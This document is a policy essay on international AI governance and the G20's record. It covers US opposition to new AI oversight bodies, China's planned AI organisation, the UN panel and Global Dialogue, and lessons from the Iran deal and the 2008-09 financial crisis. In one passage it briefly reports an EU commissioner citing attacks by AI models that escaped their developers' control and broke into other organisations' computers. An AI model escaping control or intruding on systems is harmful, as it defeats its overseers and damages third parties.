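The United States, which chairs the G20, made the clearest recent attempt at blocking. Before innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill on 1 September 2026, a White House official said the country would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada had indicated that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

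Washington says it supports some rules for AI. At a G7 ministers' meeting in December 2025, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against "undue regulatory burdens" but added that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver the full benefits of AI (quoted in Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*). The White House wanted rules for particular sectors that reflected each country's priorities. On this view, a medical regulator understands the risks of AI in a hospital better than a general AI authority would. After the Chapel Hill meeting, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the ministers' statement gave entrepreneurs "the confidence to invest in their ideas" (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)).

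News reports suggested that the Americans got what they asked for. The Carolina Principles advise against new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Eastland and a Bloomberg article in The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

Neither the published text of the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) nor the longer G20 statement adopted at the same meeting rules out new bodies. In the Principles, ministers say they aim to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also want governments to consider what would be lost by delaying a useful technology. They call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while "allowing for engagement in international discussions".

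Negotiators may have dropped the clause, or reporters may have treated the American request as part of the result. China's support makes it less likely that members understood the Principles as a ban, because its government had hosted the signing of an agreement to found a new AI organisation only six weeks earlier.

The ministers' statements allow for work that standing bodies already do. The ministers supported voluntary international cooperation, and their longer statement encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to the task of the network of AI institutes. A body that tests models and publishes advice would fit this language, but the passage on sovereignty would be much harder to reconcile with a body that could order a developer to delay a release.

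The passage still matters politically because, Stan argues, national governments cite G20 language when they act at home. An opponent of Canada's board could quote the ministers on sovereignty, but a supporter could also quote them, because the Principles allow new rules where existing law leaves a gap. Andrew Bailey had just warned the same governments of such a gap in the release of frontier models.

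The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the gap exists. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at Chapel Hill that governments should regulate actual harm and not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to recent attacks by AI models that had escaped their developers' control, and said governments needed to prepare for such risks together (The Star). Sector rules can deal with a faulty medical device, but they are poorly suited to a model that breaks into other organisations' computers before its release as a product.

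Washington also uses new institutions when they suit its aims. In June 2026 its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI, added ten partners, according to Tanner and colleagues. At home, a government centre tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Washington objects specifically to oversight bodies that might restrict developers.

### A shorter agenda and two missing guests

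The United States has also narrowed the G20's agenda. In December 2025 it promised to return the forum to its "core mission of driving economic growth and prosperity", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to host meeting of G20 officials without South Africa's participation*. American officials argued that the G20 had drifted into political "wedge issues" and broad development goals, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Brazil ran 22 working groups in 2024, compared with four under the American presidency.

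The argument has some merit. Leaders cannot give serious attention to the work of 22 groups, and a long list of topics encourages vague promises. A shorter agenda could produce fewer but firmer requests to standing bodies.

It has not done so for AI safety. The innovation group, one of the four, covers AI, but mainly as a source of growth and jobs. Bailey's warning went to the finance ministers, while the innovation ministers were negotiating principles for AI.

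The agenda also changes with the chair. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, leaders at the 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States did not attend, called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI and drew on work on ethics by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. A standing body that relied on the G20 for direction would have received nearly opposite signals within a year.

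The decision not to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to Miami is part of the same effort. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026), a Reuters report of 4 December, attributes it to an attempt to streamline an agenda that Washington considers unwieldy. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US snubs IMF, World Bank chiefs from Trump’s G20 leaders summit* (2026), says a White House official complained in 2025 about a "ballooning" guest list. The White House did not immediately respond to either agency's questions about the decision.

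Leaving out the heads of the IMF and the World Bank saves little space, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio expected 34 countries to attend, including 12 to 14 observers. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had attended every G20 leaders' summit since taking office in 2019, and Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, had attended all three since 2023.

A wider distrust of international institutions may have played a part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier criticised the IMF and the World Bank for straying into subjects such as climate change. But *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* also reports that relations have improved as both institutions have moved closer to American priorities, so a simple snub is a less convincing explanation.

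It is too early to say this is exclusion in the stronger sense. The two institutions are losing their place at the leaders' meeting, but an IMF spokesperson said the Fund remained closely engaged with the American authorities. The United States is also the largest shareholder in both, so it has other ways to use their expertise. The loss would be more serious if leaders in Miami took decisions on debt or financial stability that IMF staff had not helped to prepare. Even then it might be short-lived, since Britain intends to make debt and international finance a priority in 2027.

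### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building the body most likely to become a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the APEC summit later that year. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters will provisionally be in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation.

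Signing an agreement does not by itself create a working organisation. The International Renewable Energy Agency began with more than twice as many signatures, but its statute took nearly 18 months to come into force because enough governments had to ratify it. China can probably provide much of the money and the offices, but the organisation would then depend heavily on one government.

China presents its AI diplomacy as support for the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. But the organisation in Shanghai has a separate founding agreement, and Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Both descriptions could prove accurate if the organisation helps countries to use AI and leaves scientific assessment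 and global negotiations to the UN.

Governments want such help. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, they were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use and govern AI first, while most other groups chose safety. The UN has few resources of its own for this, so an organisation that provided training, computing power or open models could fill a gap. Countries could join for those benefits without accepting China's views on how to control frontier models.

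Competition would be more direct if the organisation set its own standards or tested models. China is outside the network of AI institutes, and in July a Chinese state research academy launched a separate initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. If the Shanghai organisation adopted that work, developers could face two sets of tests from groups with different members. The two groups could still compare results by testing the same openly available model.

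## Who is in the small group and why outsiders comply

The founders of an AI body have to decide which states need to belong to it. A small group can agree faster than the UN's 193 members, but it achieves little if its members do not control the problem or if other countries ignore its decisions.

### The case for few members

In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for *Foreign Policy*, the journalist Moisés Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead invite, for each problem, the smallest number of countries that could make the largest difference. He called this the "magic number". The political economist Miles Kahler had coined the term "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and Naím popularised it.

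Naím suggested a group of about 20 countries for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. For HIV/AIDS he suggested 19, the countries with nearly two-thirds of the deaths. He chose the climate group by who caused the problem and the HIV/AIDS group by who suffered most from it. For frontier AI these two methods give very different groups, since few countries build the models but almost any country could suffer from their misuse.

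If the small group is defined by who builds AI, its members are the United States and China. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives very similar shares for May 2025, so these figures leave out more than a year of construction. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the electrical power its chips use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

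### Testing, chips and misuse

A government can most easily require tests from developers in its own territory. The United States could therefore cover most of the leading models alone, and nearly all of them together with China. Other countries can contribute expertise, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. The EU can make tests a condition of selling in its market, but a developer may respond by releasing the model elsewhere first.

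Controlling the supply of chips requires a different group, which does not have to include China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). ASML in the Netherlands has at least 80% of the market for the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

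Taiwan would be difficult to include in a universal body because it is not a UN member. The American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the end of June, got around a similar difficulty by having Taiwan endorse its principles in a separate statement, as Tanner and colleagues report. A group of chip producers would also need customs officers in countries that make no advanced chips to help with enforcement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds trade data consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

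Preventing misuse takes the largest group. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and alter the model, and the developer can no longer monitor its use. Detecting a fraud or cyberattack then depends on police, banks and software companies wherever the criminals and victims are. The UN panel's report gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Officials in Washington or Beijing might not discover either problem without help from the countries affected.

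### When a major power is missing

A group would lack jurisdiction over 55% of the notable models of 2025 without the United States, and over 33% without China. A group without either country would cover 12%, and probably a smaller share of the most capable models. It could share test methods and set rules for its own markets, but it could not decide whether a frontier model was released.

A group of the United States and its allies would have a different weakness. If its members held a model back, a Chinese developer might publish the weights of one with similar abilities. That possibility would give American companies a reason to resist the restriction. According to Tanner and colleagues, experts and officials who discussed the summer's summits in July doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. Their examples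 included responding to incidents with open-weight models and reporting AI risks to the financial system.

### The countries without a say

The UN panel's report also says that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions. That count comes from a UN advisory body's 2024 survey of seven non-UN initiatives, so it predates the UN's own Global Dialogue. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the Dialogue's closing plenary in July that countries left out of governance are exposed to the risks like everyone else, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*).

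Naím expected this complaint. He thought exclusion was a smaller problem than stalemate, and he wanted each deal to be open to any country willing to follow its rules. But a country that joins later can only accept or refuse rules that others wrote. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), an early reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that the debate almost entirely ignored legality and how norms are made. Six months after Naím's essay, several governments at Copenhagen refused to adopt a climate accord that a smaller group had drafted without them.

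How much the exclusion matters depends on what the small group decides. If the United States and China stopped the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, Namibia would be safer even though nobody had consulted it. If they decided which countries could buy advanced chips, or how much risk everyone should accept in return for faster progress, their interests could easily conflict with Namibia's.

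### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Every state has access to the two bodies that the UN created in August 2025. Their rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and the United States and China each have two. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so once appointed.

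The panel assesses existing research in one summary report a year and in shorter briefs. It may not prescribe policies, and it has no right to test models or demand data from companies. Neither the panel's mandate nor the Dialogue's covers military AI, which includes some of the uses that most worry the major powers.

The General Assembly adopted these rules by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour, according to the Associated Press. The Dialogue's funding is uncertain because the UN allocated it no new regular funding, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

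The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year. The panel presented its preliminary report at the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

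Attendance was less equal than membership. A speaker who reported back from the human rights discussions said visa refusals had kept some African participants away, and those who came had spent an average of €2,500 to get there, while some others had paid €200. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay propose a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel.

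The session produced a summary by its two co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary found "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. Few governments would object to any of these, and none of them settles when a developer should hold back a model. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that other forums had already documented many of the harms discussed, so what is mainly missing now is action. They point out that the UN can bring people together but lacks the authority to enforce what those people say.

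### A "Dialogue of Dialogues"

UN officials do not claim that the Dialogue should replace smaller groups. Before the Geneva session, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called it a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The phrase came up again at the closing plenary, where Under-Secretary-General Guy Ryder said the UN could be a reference point for the G7, the G20 and others, because only the UN can bring all 193 countries into the discussion.

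Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes that small coalitions work on shared problems, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and that the UN connect them. One early goal, which Costa Rica suggested, is "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning that countries would agree on common terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other governments could use. Chatham House accepts that this could not restrain the United States or China.

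Few formal mechanisms support the idea so far, and the resolution does not require the G7 or anyone else to report to the Dialogue. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a formal channel between the panel's scientists and the diplomats, and a common safety baseline built from existing texts, including the G7's Hiroshima code and the commitments companies made in Seoul. If the UN adopted such a baseline, rules written by small groups would gain wider support, and countries outside those groups would have a chance to change them before adoption.

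The UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next session in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. The co-chairs have a harder task this time because the resolution requires them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

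### Negotiation, endorsement and verification

The UN has long turned small groups' deals into agreements that other countries accept. Jochen Prantl (2005) argued in *Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council* that negotiation and approval had become increasingly separate, with informal groups doing more of the diplomacy and the Council giving the results collective legitimacy. For example, five Western governments negotiated a plan for Namibia's independence from South Africa, which the Council endorsed in 1978. Compliance was slow, however, and Namibia did not become independent until 1990.

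The Iran nuclear agreement of July 2015 added a third task, verification. Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States negotiated with Iran, and the EU coordinated the talks. Iran promised to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67% for 15 years, far below the roughly 90% typical of nuclear weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions.

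Six days later the Security Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231. The negotiators needed the Council because it had imposed some of the sanctions on Iran, and all UN members had a duty to enforce them. The IAEA, which already had inspectors in Iran, checked whether Iran was complying. In January 2016 it confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps, and the main sanctions relief began the same day.

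The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could not protect Iran by vetoing their return, because no vote was needed to restore them.

The agreement failed anyway. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the limits. He restored American sanctions and threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. European governments tried to protect this trade, but large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran because they could not risk losing access to American finance. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Britain, France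 and Germany then started the 30-day procedure, and the UN sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had legal force.

Dividing the work gave the agreement legal force and reliable evidence, but neither could keep a major power in it. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness. It would also lack an inspection body, since neither the UN panel nor the network of AI institutes has the right to enter a developer's laboratory. The automatic penalty would be the easiest part to copy. Negotiators could write one into an agreement on chips or computing power so that no single government could block the penalty.

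### How lists reach non-members

Non-members respond to the Financial Action Task Force's lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering because they fear losing access to banks, the same fear that drove Total out of Iran. A bank in London may ask more questions about a payment from a listed country, or close the accounts that that country's banks use for foreign payments. Importers and families who receive money from abroad then have reason to complain to their government.

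Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 banks with no physical presence there. In December 2001 the task force asked its members to apply countermeasures against Nauru. Nauru abolished the banks, and the task force took it off the list in October 2005.

Broader evidence supports this. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the Financial Action Task Force put a country on its list for increased monitoring. The figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listing made governments more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the international standard.

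The task force gives outsiders some voice through nine regional bodies, whose members evaluate one another. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through these bodies, although the task force's own members still write them. The lists also lead some banks to stop serving charities or money-transfer companies altogether because checking them costs too much, which can push payments into channels that are harder to trace. A list has little effect on a government like North Korea's, which has few foreign banking ties to lose.

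Access to chips, cloud services and models could give outsiders a reason to comply with AI rules, as access to banks does in finance. Governments already worry about losing it. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July discussion said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Suppliers could use a published list of countries that failed to prevent serious misuse to decide where to take more care. China is not yet a full alternative source, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

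The comparison with the money-laundering lists has limits. Banks in dozens of countries respond to those lists, whereas one government has most of the influence over advanced chips and could use a list to win trade concessions. Pressure of this kind would also work best on countries that import their AI and least well on the United States and China, where most of the danger from new models arises.

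### Company executives at the leaders' table

Companies are also outsiders, since they belong to no leaders' forum, but no agreement on frontier AI would work without them. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. At Evian in June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch with G7 leaders. In July a new AI for Good Global Commission met in Geneva. Its roughly 44 members include presidents and prime ministers as well as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Amazon's Andy Jassy, and its first priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline. Executives also addressed the Security Council's session on AI in September.

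The executives bring knowledge that governments lack. According to the United Nations panel's report, developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Executives can also make commitments on the spot about their own products and tell leaders what would have to change before their companies slowed down. Tallinn said in Geneva that the heads of the top AI companies would like to move more slowly but feel unable to because of commercial and geopolitical competition. If that is true, they need governments to restrain their rivals at the same time.

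The same executives have a large financial interest in the outcome. They may stress distant dangers over present harms, or favour rules that a large company can afford and a new competitor cannot. They also sell to the governments they advise, and leaders at a short lunch have little chance to check what they hear. Members of the UN panel must declare their interests, but the G7 has no comparable rule for its guests. None of the developers named above is Chinese. Camelli and de Mooij think companies need to be included in UN talks because they control most of the technology, but warn that small states could then have to negotiate with firms as well as with other governments.

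Drug regulators use companies' expertise without giving them the final decision. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for testing medicines. Company scientists help draft the guidelines, but only the regulators adopt them. AI developers could help write tests on the same terms, provided governments employed enough specialists to notice when a company proposed a test its own model would easily pass.

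## What leaders and institutions did in the financial crisis of 2008–09

The G20's response to the financial crisis of 2008–09 is the usual example of how small groups of leaders can act quickly in an emergency. Its leaders first met in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. By then, central banks had already started lending one another hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2009 the leaders announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, but that total included old promises and counted some money several times.

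### A year without a diagnosis

The crisis began in the American mortgage market. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage-related assets. For the next 13 months most governments treated the trouble as an American problem. Standing bodies did little better. In June 2008 the BIS still thought central banks should lean towards raising interest rates, and the IMF's internal evaluators later found that the Fund had failed to see the crisis coming.

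Edwin Truman's *International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (2019) argues that this delay made the damage worse everywhere, because governments could not agree on a response until they agreed on what was wrong. Truman is a former official of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) and the US Treasury, and his paper gives the most detailed chronology of what followed.

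One early request did prove useful. In October 2007 G7 ministers backed an American proposal that the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, study the causes of the turmoil. A year later the forum had produced a dozen documents, and G20 leaders based their first plan for financial reform on them. But the study was about preventing the next crisis and offered little help with the one under way.

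### What happened before the leaders met

European banks had bought American assets with short-term dollar loans. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, the banks needed dollars, which European central banks could not create. The Fed supplied them through currency swaps. In a swap, the Fed gives the European Central Bank (ECB) dollars in exchange for euros, and the two agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks and takes the loss if one of them doesn't repay.

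The Fed opened small swap lines with the ECB and the Swiss central bank in December 2007. Within two weeks of Lehman's bankruptcy filing on 15 September 2008, it had added seven more central banks and raised the total available to $620 billion. In mid-October it removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland. At the end of the month it offered $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, but it turned down Iceland. Borrowing peaked in mid-December at more than $580 billion, over half of it by the ECB. *Legacies of 2008* (Helleiner, 2016) describes these swaps as the first and often neglected example of cooperation in the crisis.

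On 8 October the Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland also cut interest rates together, most of them by half a percentage point, but markets continued to fall. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had told colleagues that a joint cut would help the ECB out of an awkward position, since it had raised its rate in July.

On 10 October 2008, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to use "all available tools" to keep important financial institutions from failing. Euro-area leaders agreed on 12 October to follow a British plan to put public money into banks and guarantee their debts. The next day Britain effectively nationalised the Royal Bank of Scotland, and the US Treasury persuaded nine large banks to accept government capital.

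Central banks could move first because they already had the legal power to lend. The Fed told the Treasury and the State Department about its plans for the four emerging economies but made the decision itself. Rescuing banks with taxpayers' money was harder. The US Congress rejected a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September and passed it four days later, after share prices had plunged.

### Washington, London and Pittsburgh

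On 18 October the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, urged President George W. Bush to invite the G8 and a few other countries to a summit. Bush had already decided to hold one after the American election. Governments disagreed about which countries to add to the G8, so the United States used the G20, which had existed since 1999 as a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. This avoided a long argument about membership and gave the leaders officials who already worked together.

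The leaders met in Washington on 15 November. In the G20's *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they noted that their countries had already taken "urgent and exceptional measures". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2008), issued the same day, reported that credit markets were beginning to thaw. The leaders supported government spending "as appropriate", called for a larger Financial Stability Forum and promised not to raise trade barriers for a year, but they could not agree on what had gone wrong. Truman points out that their account of the causes gave 101 words to finance and only 40 to the wider economy.

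The recession had spread to emerging economies by the time the leaders met in London on 1–2 April 2009. In *The G20 London Summit Commitments*, Guebert counts 88 commitments in the G20's *Global Plan for Recovery and Reform* (2009). Besides agreeing the $1.1 trillion package, the leaders claimed to be carrying out a $5 trillion fiscal expansion. They also extended the trade promise to the end of 2010 and turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. They asked the new board and the IMF to report on progress to finance ministers that November.

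Some of this probably did need leaders. European officials disliked a plan for the IMF to create $250 billion in new reserves, but Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, lobbied their leaders directly. As officials drafted the statement overnight, several said they personally opposed the idea but had orders to support it. A dispute over tax havens also nearly wrecked the summit. France wanted action against them, and China took this as criticism of Macau. In the final text, the leaders only noted that the OECD had published a list.

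The leaders met again in Pittsburgh on 24–25 September. In the G20's *Leaders' Statement* (2009), they described a "critical transition from crisis to recovery" and named the G20 as their main forum for economic cooperation.

### What was in the $1.1 trillion

The largest part was $500 billion for the IMF to borrow from its members. The Fund had only about $250 billion available to lend and was quickly committing money to countries such as Hungary, Iceland and Latvia. The leaders agreed to expand the New Arrangements to Borrow, a standing agreement under which some members lend to the Fund when its own resources run short. Japan had offered $100 billion in November, and the EU had pledged €75 billion, or about $100 billion, in March. The news agency IPS reported that the United States would provide another $100 billion and China $40 billion, which left $160 billion without a named lender.

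Congress approved the American share in June 2009, and China agreed in September to lend up to $50 billion. The expanded arrangement did not come into force until March 2011. Until then, the IMF relied on its own resources and on separate loans from individual governments.

The second part was $250 billion in special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF creates by crediting its members' accounts. A government can exchange them with another member for dollars or another major currency, and it pays interest on the amount it uses. Members receive them in proportion to their quotas, or financial shares in the IMF, so the G7 countries received about 44%. Truman, who had publicly proposed an allocation of this size, expected the poorest countries to receive $17 billion and other emerging and developing countries $80 billion. The total was $250 billion because American law required the administration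 to ask Congress before supporting a larger amount. The IMF distributed the special drawing rights on 28 August 2009.

The World Bank and the regional development banks were to lend an extra $100 billion over two years. By Truman's figures, their lending on ordinary terms in 2009–11 was $126 billion higher than it would have been at the 2005–07 rate. Lending had already started to rise in 2008, and compared with that year's rate, the increase over the three years was about $100 billion.

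The remaining $250 billion was for trade finance, the short-term credit that covers goods between shipment and payment. Export credit agencies, government bodies that lend to or insure exporters, were to provide much of it. The total was based on the assumption that each loan would be repaid and lent again every 90 days for two years, so a little over $30 billion would have been enough to reach it.

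The journalist Chris Giles, in *Numbers mask lack of specifics*, found only $3–4 billion of new money for trade finance in an annex to the London statement. Giles estimated that the whole package contained less than $100 billion of new commitments and thought most of them would have happened without the summit. That total must exclude the special drawing rights, which Giles accepted were new but which went mostly to rich countries. Amandla's campaigning article *G20 “trillion” dollar magic trick* gave a higher estimate, that just under half of the package was new or guaranteed.

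| Part of the package | Announced | New in April 2009 | What arrived | Who delivered it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF borrowing | $500 billion | At most $300 billion | Separate loans from 2009; full arrangement in March 2011 | Member governments, through the IMF | Truman; Giles |
| Special drawing rights | $250 billion | All of it | $250 billion in August 2009 | IMF | Truman |
| Development lending | $100 billion | Partly lending brought forward | $126 billion above the 2005–07 rate, over three years | World Bank and regional banks | Truman; Giles |
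| Trade finance | $250 billion | $3–4 billion | Hard to measure, because the target counted the same money repeatedly | Export credit agencies and development banks | Giles |

The special drawing rights and the development lending total about $350 billion, a reasonable estimate of the support that was both largely new and delivered within a few years. The summit may also have led to some of the later loans to the IMF.

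Emergency funding can help even if it isn't used. Brazil never drew on its swap line with the Fed, and Mexico drew only once, as a precaution. Even so, the cost of insuring Brazilian, Mexican and South Korean government debt against default fell by two to three percentage points after the Fed announced the lines. The London total may have reassured investors in the same way, even though much of the money did not yet exist.

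### The promises on stimulus and trade

The $5 trillion of fiscal expansion was less than it seemed. The British Treasury explained that the figure was the cumulative increase in G20 government borrowing between 2008 and 2010. IMF staff put the change in G20 budget balances in 2009 at $2.7 trillion, although the leaders' figure covered a further year. Both figures include automatic stabilisers, which are the extra unemployment benefits and lower tax receipts that a recession brings without any new decision.

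Before the London summit, governments argued about whether automatic stabilisers should count as stimulus. The United States and Britain wanted to count only new measures, while continental European governments preferred to rely on the stabilisers they already had. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* (2010) calls this a false debate, because both kinds of spending support demand. Together they averaged 2.6% of GDP a year in 2008–10, above the 2% that the IMF had asked for. This total is good evidence that the world economy received enough support, but not that the summit changed governments' policies, because it includes benefits they would have paid anyway.

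The timing of the new measures also weakens the case that the G20 prompted them. China announced a stimulus of four trillion yuan, about $586 billion, six days before the Washington summit. Congress passed the American package of $787 billion in February 2009, six weeks before the London summit. Germany offers better evidence of peer pressure. Its finance minister attacked "crass Keynesianism" in December 2008, yet the country adopted the world's third-largest stimulus in 2009, according to Drezner's *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012). But German exports were also collapsing, which gave the government its own reason to spend.

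Governments broke their promise not to restrict trade, but the surge in protectionism they feared did not follow. World trade fell by almost 20% between April 2008 and January 2009. Within six months of the crisis, 17 of the G20's 20 members had introduced a total of 47 measures to restrict trade. But protectionist measures introduced in the first year after the crisis peaked affected less than 0.8% of world trade, and those introduced in 2010 affected 0.2%. By 2011, governments were opening fewer cases against cheap imports than at any time since the World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995.

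Some economists credit the promise, along with close monitoring by the WTO, the World Bank and independent researchers. But the WTO's binding rules already limited what most governments could do, and many companies depended on imported parts. Judged by the number of violations, the promise failed, though it may still have given finance ministers a useful argument against larger tariffs.

### Who deserves the credit

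Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who had been pessimistic during the crisis, later argued that global institutions had performed well. He did so in the 2012 paper, the article *The System Worked* (2013) and a 2014 book of the same name. World industrial output was 10% above its earlier level four years after the recession began, whereas it was a third below four years after the crash of 1929. Drezner attributes the difference to American financial power, a dense network of institutions that already favoured open markets, and broad agreement among economists on free trade.

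Others give more credit to the Fed. In *The Status Quo Crisis*, Helleiner argues that the G20 contributed much less to managing the crisis than it claimed. He points out in an interview (Good Authority, *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis*, 2015) that the Fed had set up all its swap lines before the first leaders' summit. A review of Drezner's book in Boston Review agrees that good policy prevented a depression, but credits improvisation by individual states. The reviewer sees little sign that the IMF or the G20 mattered, though the WTO probably did, and asks whether governments were cooperating at all or just doing what they already wanted.

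China's supporters also have a case. Emerging and developing economies grew by 2.8% in 2009, while advanced economies shrank by 3.3%. Chinese spending accounts for part of the difference, both in China and in the countries that sold it raw materials.

Drezner and Helleiner disagree partly about what counts as "the system". Drezner includes central banks and their swaps, whereas Helleiner treats the swaps as American policy. Both think the swaps were crucial. They disagree more clearly about whether the G20 added much, a question that different kinds of evidence could help to answer.

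Share prices reached their lowest point in early March 2009, almost a month before the London summit, which counts against the claim that the summits stopped the panic. But investors may have anticipated some of the package, since proposals for London were already under discussion earlier in the year. The Fed's contribution is hard to test by comparing countries that had swap lines with similar countries that did not, because the Fed deliberately chose countries with sound policies.

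Records of what governments planned before and after each meeting would be better evidence of the G20's influence. If a draft German budget grew after a call from another leader, that would suggest the G20 had an effect, but less so if it grew after bad export figures. Such evidence exists for the special drawing rights, because officials said that their leaders had overruled them, but not for most of the stimulus.

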